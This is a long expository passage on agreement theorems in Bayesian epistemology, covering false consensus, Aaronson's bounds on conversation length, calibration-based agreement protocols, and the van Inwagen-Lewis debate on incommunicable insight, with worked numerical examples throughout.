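An exchange of estimates always ends in agreement, but the agreed estimate may reflect none of the two people's private information. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private and then estimate the probability that the coins match. Whatever Ann sees, Ben's coin has an even chance of being the same, so she says 1/2. Ben says 1/2 for the same reason. Because each would say 1/2 whatever their own coin showed, the announcements reveal nothing about the coins, and both will keep saying 1/2 forever. If they told each other what they had seen, both would know whether the coins match.

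This is consistent with Aumann's theorem. The estimates are common knowledge from the start, and they equal the estimate of an outsider who has seen neither coin. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use the same example and call the result a false consensus.

Polemarchakis found that whether this happens can depend on who speaks first. Suppose Ben's coin is replaced by a die that shows heads, tails or a blank with equal probability. A match wins. A blank loses if Ann has heads, but if she has tails, another toss decides the result. Suppose also that Ann and Ben both have heads.

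- If Ann speaks first, she says 1/3. With tails she would have said 1/2, so Ben knows that she has heads and that they have won.
- If Ben speaks first, he says 1/2. He would have said the same with tails, but 1/4 with a blank, so he has ruled out only the blank. Ann is now in the position of someone with two fair coins to compare. She says 1/2, and they are stuck there.

The evidence and the people's honesty are the same in both cases. Polemarchakis also gives an example in which a truthful public announcement leaves two people stuck in this way, even though both already knew the fact announced.

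### How rare such cases are

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis regarded cases like the matching coins, where evidence goes unused, as exceptional. They proved that if the prior is chosen at random, then with probability 1 a single step of their process brings two people to the estimate they would have reached by pooling their information.

The reason is that these cases need exact ties. With the coins, Ann's estimate is 1/2 whether hers lands heads or tails, so Ben can't infer her result from it. If Ben's coin landed heads 51% of the time, Ann would say 51% with heads and 49% with tails. Ben could then infer her result and would know at once whether the two coins matched. In general, if the probabilities have no special pattern, each thing Ann could have learned leads her to a different number, so Ben can infer everything relevant that she knows from her first announcement.

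The long stalls also depend on ties. Adding one losing red A to the raffle would make Ann's estimate 27/37 for red and leave it at 3/4 for every other color. Her first answer would then reveal the color, and the conversation would end almost immediately. Anyone who takes the result as a reason not to worry about lost information therefore has equal reason not to excuse a stalled conversation as rational.

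This result is of limited use for real conversations because it assumes that people state and interpret their estimates with perfect precision. If Ann rounds to the nearest ten percent, she announces 50% whether her estimate is 49% or 51%, so Ben cannot tell which evidence she has. If there are a thousand things she might have learned, Ben has to distinguish a thousand possible numbers and know which evidence each one corresponds to. People do not give probabilities to that many digits, and probably could not if they tried.

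Suppose Ann has heard a suspect's alibi, that he was on the 9:10 train, and Ben knows that the 9:10 was cancelled. The alibi lowers Ann's estimate that the suspect is guilty. Ben's estimate doesn't change, because the cancellation means nothing to him on its own. In theory, every possible alibi could lead Ann to a slightly different number, and Ben could work out from hers that she had heard about the 9:10. In practice, he would learn only that she had heard something in the suspect's favor. They would probably settle on a lower estimate, even though together they have good evidence that the suspect lied. If Ann cannot share her evidence, reporting her estimate does not solve this problem.

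### When agreement does use all the evidence

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls pieces of evidence like the alibi and the cancelled train informational complements, because people learn little from either one alone but a lot from both together. Pieces of evidence are informational substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the other, such as the accounts of two witnesses who independently saw the same car.

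Kong and Schoenebeck define substitutes as evidence that is independent given the outcome, as in the rail strike example. Under that condition, an agreed estimate does reflect all the evidence Ann and Ben hold. At any point in the exchange, Ann's odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of her own evidence and by a factor for what the conversation has revealed about Ben's. That factor is the same whatever Ann has seen. So once her estimate is common knowledge, her likelihood ratio is too, and the same holds for Ben. Each has then multiplied in the other's ratio, so their shared estimate is the one they would reach by pooling their evidence.

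The coins fail the condition. They are independent of each other, but they are not independent given the outcome, because anyone who knows that they match can infer one coin's result from the other's.

*From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) proves the result for groups of any size, however the group came to agree, and *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) presents it as a general link between agreement and learning. Kong and Schoenebeck add that when people nearly agree, they have used nearly all the information. This finding is much more robust than the result about probability 1, because it does not depend on inferring evidence from the last decimal place of an estimate. But it covers only one kind of evidence. When two people have examined different aspects of a question, and what one found changes the meaning of what the other found, they can agree while both miss what their findings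 show together.

### Hearing only an average

Ann and Ben heard each other's exact estimates, but people in a large group may hear only a summary, such as the average. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page proved in 1986 that if everyone shares a prior and the average of their estimates is common knowledge, then all the estimates are equal.

This is surprising, because it seems that one person's estimate could rise while another's fell, leaving the average unchanged. But an estimate based on evidence, if it varies at all among the states still open, tends to be higher when the event is going to happen than when it isn't. So if anyone's estimate varied, the group's average would also tend to be higher when the event was going to happen. An average that is common knowledge is the same in every open state, so nobody's estimate can vary. Each person's estimate is then common knowledge too, and by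 Aumann's theorem they are equal.

When the average is not yet common knowledge, the group can announce it, update, announce the new average and continue. In the nine-state example, the announced averages would be 5/12, 5/12 and 1/3. The first announcement rules out every state above 4, and the second rules out state 4. By the third, Ann and Ben both estimate 1/3. McKelvey and Page later tested a process of this kind in the laboratory (*Public and Private Information*, 1990).

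Bergin (1998) explains in *Common Knowledge With Monotone Statistics* that the theorem requires a summary that adds up one term for each person, with each term rising whenever that person's estimate rises. The average has this form, but the median does not. Suppose Ann and Ben know nothing about the toss of a fair coin, while Carl has seen it land. The median estimate of heads is 1/2 whichever way it fell, so Ann and Ben learn nothing when it is announced and can stay at 1/2 forever while Carl is certain. They would learn the result from the average, which would be 2/3 if the coin landed heads and 1/3 if it landed tails.

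Bergin showed that a wider range of summaries works if the estimates tend to rise and fall together, or if the partitions are independent random draws. The summary must rise whenever any one person's estimate does, which still rules out the median.

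## How long the conversation must be and whether its answer is right

An exchange of estimates has to end, but the limit given so far on its length rises with the number of different things each person could have learned. For two adults arguing about economic policy, that number is enormous, and each would also have to work out what every announcement implies across all of those possibilities. A practical objection to the agreement theorems is therefore that real people lack the time and computing power to do what the theorems describe, so they could keep disagreeing even with a common prior and perfect honesty.

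Aaronson (2005) proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the conversation does not have to be absurdly long, although he had initially conjectured that it might.

### A limit that ignores how much people know

Aaronson counted Ann and Ben as agreeing if their estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if ε and δ are both 0.1, their estimates are within ten percentage points of each other at least 90% of the time. He proved that the ordinary exchange of estimates produces this level of agreement after at most 1/(δε²) announcements.

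| Tolerated gap (ε) | Tolerated chance of a wider gap (δ) | Most announcements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 25% | 64 |
| 10 points | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 point | 10% | 100,000 |

The limit depends mostly on the factor 1/ε², which is 100 for a gap of ten points and 10,000 for a gap of one point. The formula does not include how much Ann and Ben know, so the limit is the same whether they have vast private information or very little.

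The proof relies on the fact that error is limited and each surprise reduces it on average. The error of an estimate is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. After Ann announces her estimate, Ben can use both her number and his own evidence, so on average his new estimate is at least as accurate as hers. The expected squared error falls by the expected square of the gap between the two estimates.

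We can check this in the example where Ann and Ben each toss a coin of unknown bias once. Ann's first estimate, 2/3 or 1/3, has an expected squared error of 2/9. After hearing it, Ben knows the results of both tosses, and his expected squared error is 5/24, which is lower by 1/72. The gap between her estimate and his new one is 1/12 if the tosses match, which happens two times in three, and 1/6 if they don't. The expected squared gap is therefore also 1/72.

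As long as the chance of a gap wider than ε is at least δ, each announcement reduces the expected error by at least δε². The expected error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, which gives Aaronson's limit. Always saying 1/2 keeps the expected error to at most 1/4. The error therefore cannot start above 1/4, so a quarter as many announcements are enough.

The announcements don't need to be precise either. Aaronson imagined a listener, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears the conversation but has no evidence of his own. Ann says "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise, and Ben does the same. The number of announcements still grows only as 1/(δε²), although the constant factor in Aaronson's proof, which he did not try to tighten, is about 3,000.

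Some conversations take nearly that long. Aaronson constructed a chain of coins, held alternately by Ann and Ben, in which each coin matters only in combination with its neighbors. Ann's first announcement reveals her first coin to Ben. That ends their disagreement, but it also tells him what his own first coin means, which creates a new disagreement of the same size. For this chain, a different procedure needs only two messages. Each person sends a short list of coins in which later entries are more and more likely to be random, so the information tapers off instead of stopping just after a new disagreement appears.

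The guarantee concerns what Ann and Ben should expect before they start talking. If their shared prior is badly wrong, they could be in a situation they both considered almost impossible, and then the limit may not apply.

### What limited computing power costs

Counting announcements leaves out the thinking between them. If Ann and Ben's knowledge comes to n yes-or-no facts, there are up to 2ⁿ possible states, and a perfect Bayesian would have to consider them all. Aaronson asked whether people who cannot do this could still have the same kind of conversation as people who can. He assumed that they can work out the answer for any fully described state and can imagine random states that fit what either of them might know.

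Before the conversation, Ann imagines a large sample of situations that Ben might be in, given what she knows. For each one, she imagines a sample of situations that Ben would think she might be in, and so on, with one layer for each announcement to come. When Ben announces an estimate, she gives more weight to the imagined situations in which he would have announced something close to it, and she averages over them to get her new estimate.

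Sampling gives only approximate answers, and sometimes a tiny error would change what a person announces. Aaronson has both people add a little random noise to every announcement, which hides small errors and at most doubles the limit on the conversation's length. He proved that with large enough samples, a referee who had unlimited computing power, knew all the evidence and read the whole transcript could barely do better than chance at telling the two people apart from perfect Bayesians.

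The number of samples needed does not grow with n, but it is enormous because the work is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even the weak goal of getting within fifty points of each other half of the time would take Ann and Ben more than 2^36,864 steps, a number with over 11,000 digits. Getting within ten points 90% of the time would make the exponent about two million times larger.

Aaronson expected that others could reduce the amount of computation required. He also pointed out that it is so large partly because he assumed people have no direct way to imagine situations that fit what the other has already said, whereas real people probably have some ability to do this. But his starting assumptions are also generous, since estimating from one's own evidence can itself be very hard to compute. His result shows that knowing more need not make agreement harder to compute, but it doesn't provide a usable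 method.

### Calibration instead of a common prior

Later work drops the assumption of perfect Bayesian reasoning. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor and a predictive model with different information about the same patients. The model draws on far more cases, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the two exchange estimates until their estimates are close. They then learn the outcome and move on to the next patient.

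A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. This is a modest requirement, since someone who says 30% every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is calibrated. Collina and colleagues require somewhat more, which they call conversation calibration. Each party's estimates must stay calibrated when the cases are grouped by what the other party has just said. For example, among all patients for whom the model's estimate is 30% and the doctor replies 50%, about half must turn out to have the disease.

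They proved that if both parties meet this condition over enough cases, then in all but a fraction δ of the cases they come within ε of each other after at most 2/(δε²) rounds. The argument resembles Aaronson's. Among the patients for whom the model said 30% and the doctor 50%, the model was 20 points too low on average, so the doctor's reply lowers the average squared error by 0.2², or 0.04. Every wide gap lowers the error in this way, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the number of rounds with wide gaps is limited. Neither party needs a prior, or any idea of what evidence the other might have. Collina and colleagues also describe an efficient way to make any predictive model meet the condition, whoever its partner is.

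The guarantee that Collina and colleagues prove covers a long series of cases, not any particular one. With their method, on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases are enough. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 260,000 if ε and δ are both 0.25, and a billion if both are 0.1. The parties also have to learn the outcomes as they go. Doctors and weather forecasters get such feedback, but two people arguing about whether a particular war will break out do not. For a single question, Collina and colleagues get the guarantee only by assuming that both parties are Bayesians who share a correct prior, which is the assumption they had set out to avoid.

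*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps the single question and drops only the assumption of a common prior. Two agents then need on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world, which is about a million for twenty yes-or-no facts. The D term arises because the agents start from different priors, and it makes the length of the conversation depend on how much there is to know, unlike Aaronson's limit.

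Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models AI alignment as a group of N humans and AI systems that must agree on M objectives to within ε. This takes at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication, so a group of twenty needs about a hundred times as much as a pair. The paper concludes that once M or N is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid this communication.

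### Whether the agreed estimate is accurate

A short conversation is of little use if it leads to a false consensus, as it did with the matching coins. Evidence that is independent given the outcome rules this out, but that is a strict condition. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives another, called rectangle substitutes. Suppose a third person has heard the conversation so far. Ann's evidence must reduce that person's expected squared error by no more if they already have Ben's evidence than if they don't. This must hold at every stage, whatever the announcements have ruled out.

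A game shows why the substitutes condition has to hold at every stage. Ann and Ben both look at a card. Four cards in ten mean that they have won, four mean that they have lost, and two mean that they win if their private coins match. Learning Ann's card and coin cuts the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.05 for someone who has seen nothing, but only from 0.05 to 0 for someone who already knows Ben's card and coin. At the outset, their evidence therefore looks like a substitute. But when the outcome depends on the coins, neither coin is informative without the other. Ann and Ben always announce the same probability of winning, and in a fifth of all games they announce 1/2 even though their pooled information would determine the outcome.

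Frongillo and colleagues proved that where the condition does hold, people who nearly agree are also nearly accurate, however they came to agree. Accurate here means close to the estimate from pooled information. If g is a quarter of the expected squared gap between Ann's and Ben's estimates, then the expected squared gap between each of their estimates and the pooled one is at most 10 times the cube root of g.

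This is a weak guarantee in practice. To ensure that Ann is typically within ten percentage points of the pooled estimate, she and Ben would have to agree to within about six thousandths of a point. If they are typically one point apart, the formula gives a bound of 0.29, which is useless because the squared distance can never average more than 0.25. Actual pairs may do much better than this worst case. Small violations of the condition also do little harm, since they increase the squared distance by no more than the size of the violation. In the card game, the squared distance and the violation are both 0.05.

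Aaronson noted that, in general, two people can nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree sharply in the next. But if their evidence stays substitutable, once they come close enough to agreeing, they will remain fairly close however long they keep talking.

Measuring gaps in percentage points can hide disagreements about rare events. If Ann puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and Ben puts it at 1 in 10 billion, they are within one point and so count as agreeing. Frongillo and colleagues extended both Aaronson's result and their own to measures that treat this as a large gap. Under these measures, the length of the conversation still does not depend on how much the two people know.

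Often nobody can check whether the evidence meets such a condition. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds whether or not it does. When two Bayesians with a common and correct prior agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear rule that uses all the evidence they hold between them. A linear rule gives each piece of evidence a fixed weight and adds up the results. If such a rule could improve on the agreed estimate, at least one piece of evidence in it could too, and the person who holds that piece would already have used it. But in a linear rule, one fact cannot change what another means, as the cancelled train did when it turned the suspect's alibi into evidence of guilt. The guarantee therefore leaves out the cases in which people have most to gain from sharing what they know.

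### Probabilities and recommendations

People often tell each other what they would do instead of how probable they think something is. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina and colleagues) shows that exchanging preferred actions can also lead to agreement on what to do, and in fewer rounds. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows what can be lost by exchanging actions instead of probabilities.

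In a version of their example, Ann and Ben are deciding whether to invest in a project. Ann sees the first and third of three fair coins, and Ben sees the second. The project's chance of success starts at 50% and changes three times:

- It rises by 20 points if the first coin is heads and falls by 20 if it is tails.
- It rises by 15 points if the first two coins show an even number of tails and falls by 15 if the number is odd.
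- It rises by 10 points if all three coins show an even number of tails and falls by 10 if the number is odd.

They should invest if the chance is above 50%. Suppose the coins land heads, tails, heads, which makes it 45%.

| Speaker | If they state probabilities | If they only say what they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% | invest |
| Ben | 55% | invest |
| Ann | 45% | invest |

When Ann and Ben state their probabilities, each announcement reveals one more coin, and they end with the estimate they would reach by pooling their information. When they state only their actions, Ann learns nothing from Ben's answer, because he would say "invest" whether his coin were heads, which would put him at 85%, or tails, which would put him at 55%. Ann stays at 70%, and they make a bad investment. Exchanging only actions leads to the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases.

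Shi and colleagues gave pairs of language models different partial views of the same maze. Stating probabilities in words often helped the models no more than stating moves did, but their decisions consistently improved when a correction made the probabilities better calibrated. Exchanging estimates therefore helps only to the extent that the estimates are well calibrated, and learning how to correct someone's estimates requires a record of their past estimates and the actual outcomes.

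### How much of the objection survives

Lack of time explains very little of persistent disagreement, because real conversations depart from the theory at the first reply, long before any limit on their length matters. In an example of Aaronson's, Ben puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Ann answers that she puts it at 90%. If they share a prior and reason correctly, Ann should expect Ben's next estimate to average 90%, because he will then know her number as well as his own evidence. He might say 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. In real arguments, hardly anyone expects to move an opponent that far by stating one number.

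Lack of computing power is a better excuse for persistent disagreement, especially on a single question where nobody has a track record. Aaronson's procedure would then take far more computation than any person or computer can do, and calibration over many cases doesn't help. But hard calculations make both people's estimates rough, and that alone gives neither person a reason to prefer their own. The economist Robin Hanson proved that, under certain assumptions, two people with limited computing power who agree to disagree about the world must also disagree about something that does not depend on the state of the world.

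The objection is strongest against treating an agreed estimate as a substitute for shared evidence, since people can agree quickly without using all their evidence. It gives a reason to distrust some agreements but does not explain why people who have exchanged estimates still disagree widely. Aaronson wrote that before this research he would have blamed lasting disagreement either on limits of communication and computation or on someone's dishonesty, irrationality or indifference to truth. Afterwards, he blamed the assumption of a common prior.

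## Van Inwagen and Lewis on evidence that cannot be stated

In the examples so far, Ann and Ben could have described their evidence, even when a promise of secrecy kept them from sharing it. Some people who disagree say they cannot put what convinces them into words. A well-known case is the dispute about free will between the American philosophers Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis.

### An insight that van Inwagen could not pass on

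Van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Lewis thought the two were compatible. In *It Is Wrong, Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone, to Believe Anything upon Insufficient Evidence* (1996), van Inwagen asked how he could keep his view when a philosopher of Lewis's ability knew and understood every argument he could offer and still rejected it.

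Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some philosophical insight into the question that Lewis lacked. The insight would have to be incommunicable, because he had done all he could to communicate it, and Lewis had understood everything he said without coming to agree. He made the same guess about two other theses on which they disagreed: that unrealized possibilities are not physical objects, and that human beings do not extend through time as they do through space.

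Van Inwagen allowed that this guess might be wrong. He was confident only that something could justify him. Otherwise he would have to give up every philosophical opinion of any consequence, which no philosopher he knew of had done. He would also have to give up many political opinions, since well-informed and intelligent people disagree about questions such as whether capital punishment deters crime.

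The essay was mainly about a double standard. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford had held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Van Inwagen thought people applied this rule to religion but not to philosophy or politics. He asked why, if philosophers may appeal to an insight they cannot state, religious believers may not do the same.

*Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats van Inwagen's position as a clear case of bias, partly on the grounds that Lewis was smarter. One reader replied that the post could just as well have warned against disagreeing with van Inwagen. By any outward measure the two were equally well placed, and van Inwagen had never conceded that Lewis was the better philosopher.

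Van Inwagen later argued against his own suggestion. In a 2010 essay, *We're Right. They're Wrong*, he still held that people cannot pass on some kinds of evidence (quoted in Whitaker 2020, *The Epistemology of Disagreement*). But he also disagreed with equally able people about many other questions, and it would be a lucky coincidence if he had the special insight every time. If each side is equally likely to have it, the chance that he has it in all of ten independent disputes is 1 in 1,024.

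### Feldman's reply

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), Feldman answered the appeal to private insight in a discussion of theists and atheists. Students in a course he had taught disagreed about God but concluded that reasonable people can disagree. He asked whether this could be right for people who are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning and background knowledge and have told each other their evidence.

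Feldman accepted that people can never share all their evidence. A theist, for example, might have had religious experiences, or might have a strong sense that the arguments favor God on balance. The philosopher Gideon Rosen had argued that if a claim still seems obvious to someone after they meet a person who rejects it, its seeming obvious is a reason to believe it.

Feldman compared this to ordinary eyesight. Two people who think they see equally well look out of a window at a university lawn. One seems to see the dean standing there, and the other sees nobody. Until they speak, both beliefs are reasonable. Once they talk, they know that something has gone wrong with one of them, but neither has any reason to think it is the other. Each also knows that the other has had a visual experience, even though neither can share it. Feldman concluded that both should suspend judgment.

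Feldman's general principle is that "evidence of evidence is evidence". He does not discuss Lewis by name, but the principle applies directly. If Lewis says that free will still seems to him compatible with determinism after all the arguments, van Inwagen has evidence that Lewis has his own insight. Van Inwagen needs some reason to prefer his own insight besides its being his. If he has one, he can state it, and Lewis should take it into account too.

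Whitaker disagrees, arguing that a private sense of what the evidence supports can justify someone in keeping their view. Whether it does depends on how confident they are in that sense and how confident they are that the other person is their equal. Whitaker also doubts that evidence of evidence always bears directly on the disputed claim.

Feldman's principle has exceptions. The suspect's alibi, for example, is evidence of guilt to anyone who knows that the train was cancelled. But someone who knows this has a specific fact that changes what the other person's evidence means. Van Inwagen did not claim to know any such fact about Lewis's insight. Whitaker also accepts that in a long dispute between equals, each may realize that things would seem exactly the same to them if the other were right.

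### What an estimate passes on

Feldman's argument depends on the two people being equally well placed, but the agreement theorem does not. Aumann's proof also doesn't require people to be able to describe their private information. An insight counts as information if people are more likely to have it when the claim is true than when it is false. Otherwise, it gives van Inwagen no support.

Suppose that van Inwagen and Lewis have weighed every argument that either can state, and both put the probability that free will and determinism are incompatible at 50%. Each also has an intuition that is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. Van Inwagen's intuition is that the two are incompatible, so he moves to 80%. Lewis's is that they are compatible, so he moves to 20%. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out the strength of the other's intuition without hearing it described.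 The likelihood ratios are 4 and 1/4, so they cancel out, and both men return to 50%.

Now suppose they both accept that van Inwagen's intuitions on this subject are right 80% of the time and Lewis's only 70%. The pooled odds in favour of van Inwagen's view are 4 × 3/7, or 12 to 7, which is a probability of about 63%. Both should adopt that probability, so they still agree. Even if van Inwagen did have the better insight, that would not explain why they still disagreed, because Lewis should have moved towards him just from learning what van Inwagen believed.

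In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), a review of the research on agreement, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson therefore call a person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows. The summary can leave things out, as it did with the matching coins, but there the omission reduced accuracy without preventing agreement.

*Reasonable Disagreement*, a reply on the same blog, argues on van Inwagen's behalf that philosophers must have beliefs they cannot communicate, because the beliefs they can communicate do not adequately explain why they disagree about many important questions. This assumes that incommunicable beliefs would explain the disagreement, but they would not do so by themselves if the philosophers had a common prior, trusted one another and had exchanged estimates.

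One could object that the model does not fit philosophy. Its states are ways the world might be, but if determinism rules out free will, it presumably does so in every possible world. Van Inwagen notes that many philosophical claims are necessarily true or necessarily false. A perfect reasoner would then be certain whether such a claim is true.

Cowen and Hanson answer that Bayesian models can include "impossible possible states", which a person cannot yet rule out because they have not worked out every logical consequence of their beliefs. Aumann's averaging argument also works for these states, but it is less clear that two philosophers would share a prior over them.

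### How far to move on a bare report

Van Inwagen knew a great deal about Lewis's abilities. People often know much less about someone who claims to have strong evidence but says they cannot reveal it, as some insiders at AI companies do. How much a hearer should change their view then depends on how much they trust the speaker.

Suppose Ann puts the probability of some claim at 0.1, and Ben tells her only that he has strong evidence for it. If he is reliable, he would say this with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false. If he is unreliable, he would say it with probability 0.9 either way, so his report would give her no evidence about the claim.

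If Ann trusts Ben completely, the likelihood ratio is 9, and her odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%. If she is only 90% sure that he is reliable, the chance of hearing the report if the claim is false is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. The chance of hearing it if the claim is true is still 0.9, so the ratio is 5, and her odds rise to 5:9, or about 36%.

| Ann's trust before the report | Likelihood ratio | Ann's new estimate | Ann's trust after the report |
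|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 50% | 100% |
| 99% | 8.3 | 48% | 95% |
| 90% | 5 | 36% | 64% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 17% | 17% |
| 0% | 1 | 10% | 0% |

A 10% doubt about Ben's reliability cancels more than a third of the effect of his report, because a report that Ann finds surprising also counts against him. Since she thinks the claim improbable, she would expect a reliable Ben to make it only 18% of the time, but an unreliable Ben to make it 90% of the time. Hearing it therefore lowers her trust in him from 90% to 64%. Her new estimate is the average of 50%, the right estimate if he is reliable, and 10%, the right estimate if he is not, weighted by 64% and 36%.

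Even at 50% trust, Ann should move from 10% to 17%. She would be right to ignore the report only if she were certain it was worthless.

### Doubting the speaker and doubting oneself

Suppose Ben is in fact reliable, and his credence in the claim is 50%. Ann was 90% confident that he was reliable, and her credence in the claim is now 36%. Whether this gap can last depends on what she doubts.

Disagreement can persist if Ann doubts Ben's honesty. Ben knows whether he is lying and Ann does not, so his honesty is private information. He cannot convey it by saying that he is honest, because a liar would say the same. Aumann's theorem does not apply here because it requires Ben's real estimate to be common knowledge, and only his words are. If Ben could show Ann the evidence, she could judge it for herself and would have less need to trust him.

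If she doubts his judgment, the gap is harder to defend. Ben might be someone to whom weak evidence seems strong, and he would probably not notice if he were. If one in ten people in his position are like this, and he has no evidence that he isn't one of them, he should assume a one in ten chance that he is. His estimate would then also be 36%. If he has such evidence, he can tell Ann about it or report how reliable he thinks he is, and she can update on that.

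The most useful evidence would be a record of what Ben said about earlier claims that are now known to be true or false. With the numbers above, Ann learns nothing about Ben's reliability from an earlier report that proved correct, because a reliable Ben and an unreliable Ben were equally likely to make it. When the claim was false, a reliable Ben would have kept quiet nine times out of ten and an unreliable Ben only once in ten, so each such silence multiplies the odds that he is reliable by 9. If Ann starts at 50% trust, one silence raises it to 90% and a second to about 99%. A single false alarm lowers it from 50% to 10%.

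Ben can ask Ann to put her own evidence to the same test. Van Inwagen and Lewis could not settle their dispute this way, because philosophers have no agreed list of answers to check an insight against. Suppose each starts out 50% confident in van Inwagen's view and gives his own insight the full likelihood ratio of 9. Each is only 50% sure that the other is reliable, so he gives the other's insight a ratio of 1.8. Van Inwagen's odds are then 9/1.8, or 5 to 1, which is 83%. Lewis reasons the same way from his own insight and ends up at 17%.

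If each man had treated the two insights alike, either trusting both completely or doubting both equally, the ratios would have canceled and left both men at 50%. The whole gap of 67 points comes from each man doubting the other more than himself. If neither has evidence for doing so, each has a self-favouring prior, a belief held without evidence that he reasons better than the other. In that case the men disagree because their priors differ, even though both might attribute the disagreement to an insight.

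### Near-certainty in place of common knowledge

Common knowledge requires certainty at every level, and people are rarely certain that someone else is honest and competent, or even that they heard each other correctly. If the slightest doubt allowed disagreements of any size, the theorem would have little bearing on real people.

In *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced common knowledge with a weaker condition, common belief. Suppose that Ann's estimate is a and Ben's is b in every state in a set E, and that whenever the true state is in E, each of them gives at least probability p to its being in E. Either may be mistaken about whether it is in E. But as Cowen and Hanson summarize the result, the more confident Ann and Ben are, the less their estimates can differ.

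Aumann's averaging argument shows why:

1. Take all of Ann's cells that overlap E. Her estimate is a in each of them, so a is the probability of the claim given those cells together.
2. At least a share p of the probability of those cells lies inside E. So a can differ from the probability of the claim given E by at most 1 − p.
3. The same holds for Ben's cells and b. Hence a and b differ by at most 2(1 − p).

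If both are 99% confident, their estimates can differ by at most 2 percentage points. If they are 90% confident, the limit is 20 points. For example, suppose Ann knows that Ben has just checked whether the oven is off, but he hasn't told her what he found. She is 95% sure it is off, so she puts the chance that it is on at 5%. Ben found it off, so he puts that chance at 0%. Their estimates differ by 5 points, which is within the 10-point limit for 95% confidence.

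The limit depends on the confidence the two have after they have spoken. Ben's report reduced Ann's trust in him from 90% to 64%. At 64% the limit is 71 points, far more than the actual gap of 14, whereas at 90% it would be 20. A small doubt can therefore become large during a conversation, especially if one person says something the other finds hard to believe.

Cowen and Hanson argue more generally that if Ann and Ben each give only a small chance to problems such as dishonesty or misunderstanding, any difference between their estimates must be proportionately small. They reason that Ann's estimate is a weighted average of what she would think if the problem were present and what she would think if it were absent. This fits the case of the bare report. Ann's remaining doubt about Ben's reliability is 36%, and being sure that he was unreliable would lower her estimate by 40 points, so the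 difference should be about 14 points (36% of 40).

### Four assumptions that Aumann left unstated

Lederman, a philosopher, objects that Aaronson overlooks several other assumptions in Aumann's model when he blames lasting disagreement on differing priors. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four things that must be common knowledge for the proof to work:

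- which prior the two people share
- that each of them updates it by Bayes' rule
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it
- that each of them updates only on true information

The assumption about knowing that one knows can fail in ordinary perception. Suppose someone looks at a rectangle from a distance and cannot distinguish heights that differ by less than 0.6 cm. If the rectangle is 10 cm tall, she may know that it is not 11 cm tall. But as far as she can tell, it might be 10.5 cm, and then she would not know that it was not 11. So she does not know that she knows it is not 11 cm tall.

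Lederman argues that the usual reasons for these assumptions show at most that rational people satisfy them, not that it is common knowledge that they do. The paper's examples therefore drop the requirement of common knowledge. In most of them, including the one below, both people satisfy all four assumptions in the actual state.

One example can be restated with a fair die. Ann and Ben estimate the probability that the roll is even. Ann learns whether it is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, and Ben learns whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Ann's prior gives every number the same probability, and so does Ben's if the roll is low. If the roll is high, Ben has a different prior, which makes a 5 four times as probable as any other number.

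| Roll | Ann's estimate | Ben's estimate | What Ben's estimate would be on Ann's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose the roll is 1. Ann and Ben share a prior, and both have updated correctly. Neither person's estimate depends on the roll, so both estimates are common knowledge. Yet Ann's estimate is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and neither will change however often they repeat the numbers.

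If it were common knowledge that Ben had Ann's prior, everyone could infer from his "1/3" that the roll was low. Ann would then assign probability 0 if the roll were a 3, so when she said "1/2", Ben could rule out a 3 and move to 1/2. As things stand, his announcement reveals nothing, because he would also have said "1/3" if the roll had been high.

Lederman admits that such examples seem artificial, but they represent a more familiar kind of uncertainty. Even if there is a single rational prior, a rational person may not know exactly what it is. For instance, Lederman is unsure whether this prior would give a particular hypothesis about the structure of spacetime a probability above or below 50%, and thinks anyone who felt certain would be overconfident.

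In another of Lederman's examples, it is common knowledge that two people share a prior, but not which prior it is. Their estimates stay at 2/3 and 1/2. One can extend the example so that both know the prior, both know that both know it, and so on for any finite number of levels, and they still disagree.

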